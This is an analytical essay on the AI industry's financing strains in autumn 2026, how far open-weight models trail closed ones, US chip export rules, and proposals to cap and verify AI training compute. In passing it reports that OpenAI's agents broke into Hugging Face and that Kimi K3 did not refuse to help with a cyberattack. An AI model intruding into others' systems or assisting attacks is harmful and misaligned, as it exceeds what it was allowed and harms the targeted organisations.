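Nvidia bought shares in CoreWeave, which borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave rented out the computing capacity to companies such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Lenders counted on that rent and accepted the chips as security for some of the loans. Nvidia also promised that until April 2032 it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell.

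Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, owns part of the company and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. If demand for AI computing fell, then within a few months Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in CoreWeave would lose value, and it would have to pay for the unsold capacity. CoreWeave's lenders and Nvidia count as separate funders, but the same fall in demand would hurt both.

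Suppliers commonly help their customers to buy. Car makers lend money to drivers, for example, and this works as long as the drivers can repay it from their wages. Most of Nvidia's customers can also pay from their own income. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre products that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. They pay mostly from their own profits, so Nvidia is not buying its own chips.

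But the practice is spreading. Minevich says Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio built for OpenAI. Even Meta, one of the world's richest companies, has the support of Nvidia and two other chipmakers for the $95 billion it plans to raise.

### The fall in prices in autumn 2026

In October the people who pay for AI faced a common shock. War with Iran and the price of oil had pushed bond interest rates to their highest in more than twenty years, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was raising its own rates to bring inflation down (Ma, 2026, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*). Higher rates make every data centre built on credit more expensive and give investors a safe alternative to risky shares.

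CoreWeave was the first to get into trouble. The bonds it sold in June yielded 9.675 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By mid-October some of its bonds yielded 15 to 16 per cent, and by early November one yielded more than 16 per cent. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the buyer pays less for the same fixed payments. A five-year bond that pays $9.75 a year on each $100 yields almost 16 per cent once its price has dropped to $80. CoreWeave's interest payments on its existing bonds don't change, but new borrowing would cost more. CoreWeave, which lost $626 million in a recent quarter, would pay over $600 million more in interest each year if it borrowed another $10 billion at 16 per cent instead of 9.7.

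In mid-October, insurance against a default on CoreWeave's debt cost about 12 per cent of the insured sum per year. On the usual assumption that lenders lose 60 cents of each dollar in a default, a seller at that price breaks even if the chance of default is 12/60, or 20 per cent, a year. That implies a 63 per cent chance of default over five years (1 − e^(−0.2 × 5)), almost exactly the figure Minevich attributes to Reuters. The real chance is probably lower, since sellers also charge for taking the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, says its orders more than cover its debts. Deutsche Bank puts those orders at over $100 billion, about two thirds of them from customers with sound credit.

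The cloud companies published their results at the end of October. Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day, which cut its market value by $500 billion. Amazon's shares fell by about 7 per cent.

A worse day followed on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Nvidia lost 9.26 per cent, Broadcom and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC about 10 per cent each, and the main index of chip companies about 12 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. This looks like the common shock in the calculation, but almost all shares fall together on a bad day, and the broad American market also lost 4.4 per cent.

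Nvidia's market value fell from a record $5.78 trillion on 6 October to about $3.9 trillion on 13 November, the day after Jensen Huang resigned over an affair with a woman whom American intelligence had identified as a Chinese spy. CNA's *Nvidia shares set for $335 billion swing after earnings, options show*, a Reuters report, confirms the size of the fall. The scandal isn't evidence about whether AI is profitable, but it can't explain most of the loss, because about three quarters of it had happened by 5 November, a week before he resigned.

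Investors treated AI companies differently. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4 per cent on the evening it reported results that beat forecasts. Lenders kept lending to data centres that were nearly finished and asked for more interest on loans to the others. Owen (2026) reports in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* that insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. If the shock had given every funder a 90 per cent chance of withdrawing, one would expect smaller differences between companies.

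Dan Greenhaus, an investment strategist quoted by Ma, thinks people have read too much into each new sign of weakness. In January 2025, a cheap model from China's DeepSeek made investors doubt that anyone needed so many chips, but shares recovered. They also recovered after the war with Iran began and after a crash on the South Korean stock market. These recoveries are evidence that AI's funders don't withdraw at the first bad news. But in 2025 interest rates were not at a twenty-year high, and the cloud companies were still spending within their means. Greenhaus doubts that the whole industry can go on financing itself if rates keep rising.

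### Whether spending fell too

Up to the end of November, prices had fallen but the big companies' spending had not. All four cloud companies set spending records in the third quarter. Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion, but it blamed suppliers who were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had more demand than it could meet. Microsoft also offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees, which suggests that it would rather cut staff than data centres and was still interested in AI.

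Nvidia reported sales of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of the fall in its share price came after that date, so its forecasts are better evidence than those sales. On 17 November it predicted sales of $130 billion for the next quarter. It also raised its growth forecast for the year ending in January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure*.

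Nvidia expects to sell about 4 per cent more per week than in the previous quarter, after 20 per cent growth the quarter before. Its forecast for total sales is 12 per cent higher partly because the quarter has an extra week. Either supply shortages or weaker demand could explain the slowdown.

Forecasts and plans are also slow to change. Companies order chips and sign contracts for electricity long before they need them. At the end of the quarter, Alphabet alone had commitments to buy $924 billion of goods and services. Contracts like these would keep its spending up for a while even if its managers lost faith in AI, and would make the eventual cuts more painful.

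In Bank of America's November survey, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce lower capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, before the Bank of America survey, and none planned to cut their AI budgets.

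Some smaller sources of money do seem to have shrunk. Minevich says global investment in AI companies fell 57 per cent in six months, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. His figures come from a website that tracks AI funding, and Reuters and the companies' own accounts don't confirm them. Quarterly totals also depend heavily on whether one or two developers closed a very large deal, and they would have missed the money Anthropic raised on the stock market in November.

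KSL reports that private credit funds lent 28 per cent less in the third quarter than a year earlier. The figure covers all industries, and the funds had lost some business to ordinary loan markets. They raised record sums from their own investors in the year lending fell, so they have money to lend.

Investment plans for 2027 depend more on the markets than those for 2026 did. SpaceX, which went public in June, intends to invest $278 billion in its data centres in 2027, about three times as much as in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Its shares lost almost half their value in the month after the listing, NDTV Profit (2026) reports. After such a fall, the company has to find lenders to carry out its plan.

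None of these figures measures research directly. A developer may use a data centre to train new models one month and to answer customers' questions the next. It could also halve its research while the companies that rent data centres to it kept building more.

### Whether rivalry would bring a rescuer

In November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would lower its borrowing costs. Many people took this as a request for a bailout, and she withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though he said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. The week before Friar's remarks, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, a less visible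 form of public help.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. This repeats the argument from many funders and has the same weakness. It explains why a government that fears China can let one company fail, but not what that government would do if all five ran short of money at once.

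The US government has already rescued a technology company, partly because of its rivalry with China. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel by converting $8.9 billion of grants into shares. Intel was losing money, and it was the only American company still trying to make the most advanced processors in the United States. No other company could have taken its place, so Sacks's reasoning would not have applied to Intel.

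Economists who study banks describe a problem called "too many to fail". A government can close one bad bank and let the others buy it, but if most banks are in trouble, nobody is left to buy them and the government has to step in. Because bankers know this, they have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, since a bank that fails alongside others is more likely to be saved. If AI companies and their lenders expected a similar rescue, they would worry less about depending on one another. The prospect of a rescue could therefore make a collapse more likely but shorter.

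Finding the money would be harder. In October 2008 Congress authorised a one-time $700 billion to save the financial system, and the government recovered much of it. The four cloud companies plan to spend more than that this year alone. A government wouldn't need to match them. It could guarantee the debts of a company like CoreWeave, which owes about $50 billion, or fund research and let data centre construction collapse. But funding only research would sustain it at a much lower level than today's, which could still be a winter.

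Congress might also act faster than its present mood suggests. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue, the stock market crashed the same day, and the House passed a revised version four days later, even though bankers were unpopular. But ordinary people had savings in the banks, whereas they don't lose deposits when an AI company fails. Tangermann (2026), in *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, claims that AI is propping up the whole American economy. This is an exaggeration, but the closer it is to the truth, the stronger the case for a rescue would be, with or without China.

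American policy did little to help AI's funders in the weeks when share prices were falling. The Federal Reserve's higher rates made borrowing more expensive for them. Fear of China led the government to tighten chip controls on 16 November, when Nvidia's shares were already down by a third. In this case, rivalry took customers away from the industry it is supposed to protect. The new Democratic majorities will probably be no more helpful. In September most senators voted to make the owners of data centres pay more towards the electricity grid, but the bill fell short of the votes it needed under the Senate's procedural rules.

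Other governments are more willing to pay. In 2025 South Korea announced a fund of 150 trillion won, a little over $100 billion, to invest in AI, chips and other strategic industries over five years, with half the money to come from private investors. Nvidia's sales to governments and national AI projects more than tripled in a year, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, so states are a growing part of the market. But South Korea is poorly placed to rescue the world's AI industry, because its largest companies sell the memory chips that AI data centres use. A collapse would reduce its exports and tax revenue just when it needed money for the fund.

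China's government is probably the most independent of the large funders. Its banks lend where the state wants them to, and few of them depend on American investors. In early 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and announced a larger venture fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan over twenty years. One of its biggest state banks promised another trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry over five years, or about $28 billion a year. Alphabet invested almost twice that yearly amount in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chinese state money on this scale could not replace what American companies spend, but it might be enough to keep Chinese developers going, since they have learned to work with much less.

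## What open-weight models preserve and whether a halt could be enforced

Chinese developers have published many strong models, and those would remain available even if funding ended. But a better model requires new training, which takes chips, electricity, skilled people and money.

### What people could still do with published models

Running a published model takes fairly modest equipment. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, which fill about 235 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip, which data centres began buying in large numbers in 2023, holds 80 gigabytes, so four of them have room for the model and its working memory. A university could keep using such a model for years after Alibaba abandoned it, and could train it further on its own documents with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally.

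When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because the model's weights are public, Hugging Face could have done this even if Zhipu had already gone out of business.

The stock of published models is also worth much more than it was two years ago. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, can do many of the coding jobs that took Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion. They also claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, which is surely an exaggeration.

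A model becomes outdated, though, because its training data doesn't cover later events and programmers change the tools it was trained to use. Further training can slow this down, but it rarely turns a weak model into a strong one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on an index that combines many tests, on which the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

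Open models seem further behind at hacking. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

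AISI also tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they judged it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. One test used 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, while Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. However, Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with an attack.

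These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests, which developers can prepare for, with results on private ones, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor set-up there can make a model look worse than it is.

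Even an eight-month lag between open models and the best closed ones is short compared with an AI winter, which lasts for years. If every developer stopped training now, the public would keep models about as good as the best closed ones of spring or summer 2026. But the lag is short only because Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and others keep training new models. If they stopped and American companies carried on, the lag would grow by a month every month.

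### What the next model would cost

Open models take much less computation to train than closed ones, by Epoch AI's estimates. Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about eleven times as many, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150. An equally speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

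Developers seldom publish what they spend. DeepSeek said in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, assuming each chip cost $2 an hour to rent. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total. At the same cost per operation, the computation would have cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5, $90 million for GPT-5 and $700 million for Grok 4. Chips have changed since then, so these are only rough estimates.

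A single rich company or a mid-sized government could pay for a model like Kimi K2.5 in the middle of a funding winter. The staff and failed experiments would cost much more than the final training run, but Zhipu has built its models with far less money than its American competitors. Open-model research could therefore survive a crash that ended the largest training runs.

### Who would go on publishing

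Open models may be cheap partly because their developers use distillation to learn from closed models, and so benefit from some of other companies' spending. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because American companies restrict the hacking help they give customers, which leaves little for a competitor to copy. Outsiders can't tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. If American companies stopped training better models, developers who rely on distillation would have nothing new to learn from and would improve only as fast as their own research allowed.

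Most of the strong open models come from China, so the developers most likely to continue are the least exposed to an American bust. The open models from OpenAI and Google are weaker than the ones they sell. Publishing is a business decision that a company can reverse. Alibaba gives away some Qwen models and sells access to others, including the larger Qwen3-Max. Free models help a lagging company win users and help sellers of cloud computing or chips. If American competitors shrank, Chinese developers might see less reason to give their best work away.

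### Why training is easier to watch than software

An agreed halt could not recall published models, because software can be copied for free and sent across borders instantly. It would have to prevent the training of better ones, which would be easier to enforce because large-scale training depends on physical goods that few companies can make.

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the vast majority of advanced AI chips for a handful of designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A developer has to connect thousands of chips with very fast links and supply them with electricity and cooling. To train a frontier model in secret, a government would have to obtain the chips without the sellers noticing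 where they went, and then hide the building and its power supply.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He thinks chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them.

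### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already uses the chip supply to hold China back, but Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, moved to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries, and its rule took effect three days later (BIS, 2026).

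According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Suppliers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

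The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 running at full speed could finish a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about three months. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the run might take two or three times as long. The rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing to train models like those they published in early 2026, but a run the size of GPT-5's would take years.

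Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, so those companies can't avoid it by hiring a foreign firm to do the training. But the rule deleted an earlier control on exporting models' parameters that the government had never enforced. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary safety reviews don't so far cover open models. American policy is concentrating on chips and not restricting published models.

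Companies can also evade controls on chips. Investigators suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Some senators want the Commerce Department to track where AI chips go, and others want to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

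The United States also permits the sale of some powerful chips to China. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit sales of each product to China to half of what American customers receive and require an independent laboratory to check every shipment. China has shown little interest in buying the chips because it wants its own supply. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines, so they print fine patterns with older ones in more steps, which costs more and ruins more chips. As they get better at this, Washington can achieve less by refusing to sell.

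China's own chip industry would do less damage to a treaty if China had signed it. Beijing could count the output of its few advanced factories as easily as the United States and Taiwan could count TSMC's, but it would have to let foreigners check the figures. Export controls make this access more important because they encourage China to make its own chips.

### Aguirre's limits on computation

Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation that goes into any AI system. The limits would be 10²⁷ operations in total, twice the estimate for Grok 4, and 10²⁰ operations a second when running, about what 100,000 H100s can do. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ a second. He would adjust these numbers as people learned more.

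Much of the enforcement would rely on the chips themselves. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign messages, which lets others check where it is. If a station in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets the signed reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to make a round trip. The chip therefore can't be in mainland China. Manufacturers could also make a chip connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster, or make it stop after a set amount of work until its owner received a new licence. Apple already locks stolen phones remotely in a similar way.

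Aguirre says that existing AI chips have the hardware for a first version of this, and that checking would involve only a few large companies. He doesn't think the caps would prevent AGI, since a model below them could still be very capable. He therefore wants strict liability for anyone who builds a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, so that people harmed by it wouldn't have to prove its developers had been careless.

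### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much lower limits. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

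The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and bring them under inspection. Governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence work and whistleblower reports, and would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a legal private cluster could not break the limit quickly.

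Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored sites, at least at first. Scher and colleagues don't trust the remote checks that Aguirre relies on, because the technology is immature and a chip's owner could refuse to update its software. They also reject voluntary declarations, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could go on to disrupt a project directly.

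### How small a hidden site could be

Whether outsiders could spot a forbidden training run depends on its size. The table shows roughly how many H100s a developer would need to finish various runs in 90 days, if every chip worked at full speed and used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Real runs would need two or three times as many chips.

| Training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Power |
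|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty's approval threshold | 10²² | 1 or 2 | 2 kilowatts |
| Treaty's ban | 10²⁴ | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 750 | 1 megawatt |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8,500 | 12 megawatts |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | 130,000 | 180 megawatts |

A training run at Aguirre's cap would use about as much electricity as 150,000 American homes, and satellites could find the site. A run at the treaty's limit would use about as much as a large supermarket, which nobody would notice from outside, so the treaty depends on knowing where the chips are. A few hundred missing chips would be enough to break it, and smugglers may already have moved more than that.

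However, a government that slightly exceeded the limit would gain little, because its model would be like those anyone can already download. To build something far beyond today's best, it would probably need many thousands of chips, which are harder to hide and to buy quietly. A low limit therefore gives inspectors a margin for error, whereas a government that exceeded Aguirre's cap would already have passed the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates.

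The treaty would be harder to enforce against open defiance. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips, running at full speed, could do 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, a hundred times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use existing AI. They think good verification and a firm will to enforce the rules would still stop rogue states, but sanctions would do less to stop the United States or China.

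### Better methods and cheaper chips

Better training methods would steadily weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

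Developers who are catching up can improve faster than the average rate. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about one eleventh of the computation, while average improvement over that time would have reduced the computation by a factor of less than two. Distillation and an error in the estimate for GPT-5 might each explain some of the rest. If distillation explains much of it, a treaty would also have to stop developers from training on the outputs of the best existing models.

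Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods, which they admit is "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Officials would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This part would be the hardest to enforce, because new ideas can't be detected through electricity use. They also concede that a breakthrough outside today's approach that needed far less computing could defeat the treaty.

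Models can also improve without more training by reasoning for longer when they answer. The treaty's limit on training would not cover this, and the proposal describes controls on everyday use as more intrusive. Aguirre's cap on running speed addresses longer reasoning more directly.

Cheaper chips make any limit harder to enforce. Aguirre cites a study which found that the same computing power costs about 30 per cent less each year. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so at that rate an equivalent cluster would cost about $84,000 in 2030. A funding winter would reduce the number of big training runs, but it could also make a later halt harder to verify. Lenders who held chips as security would sell them to whoever paid, and inspectors would have to look for thousands of small owners instead of a few large ones.

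### Why the leader might refuse to sign

The United States would have the most to give up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused while other countries continued, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want every country to join, and they admit that their treaty would give up the American lead.

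Six months is a small loss if the treaty works. The greater fear is that it will fail, though each government would worry about a different failure. American officials would fear a secret Chinese project. Chinese officials would fear that the United States, which has more chips, would gain more if the treaty suddenly collapsed. Inspections could reassure both sides. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention never did so because it had no inspections. But inspectors with access to chips might also see trade secrets or military work, which Scher and colleagues count among the drawbacks.

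The treaty would also hurt the investors who pay for AI. The big cloud companies are building data centres because they expect better models, and a ban at 10²⁴ operations would prevent anyone from training even a model the size of GPT-4. The companies could still sell access to existing models, but many of the new buildings and chips would lose much of their value. A halt on these terms might cause a funding winter, which gives the United States another reason to refuse. Aguirre's higher cap would cost investors less, and he expects companies to keep buying chips for smaller, specialised systems.

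Neither proposal could force a great power to stop. Aguirre says the United States and China would each have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and adds that the record of preventing major powers from getting a technology they badly want "isn't great". Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with small steps, such as sharing information.

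Governments with no interest in a halt could lay some of the groundwork for enforcing one. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, The Vanguard USA reports. The senators who want to track American chips are trying to keep them out of China, but an inspector enforcing a treaty would need the same records. If governments delay keeping these records, they will have more chips to find later.
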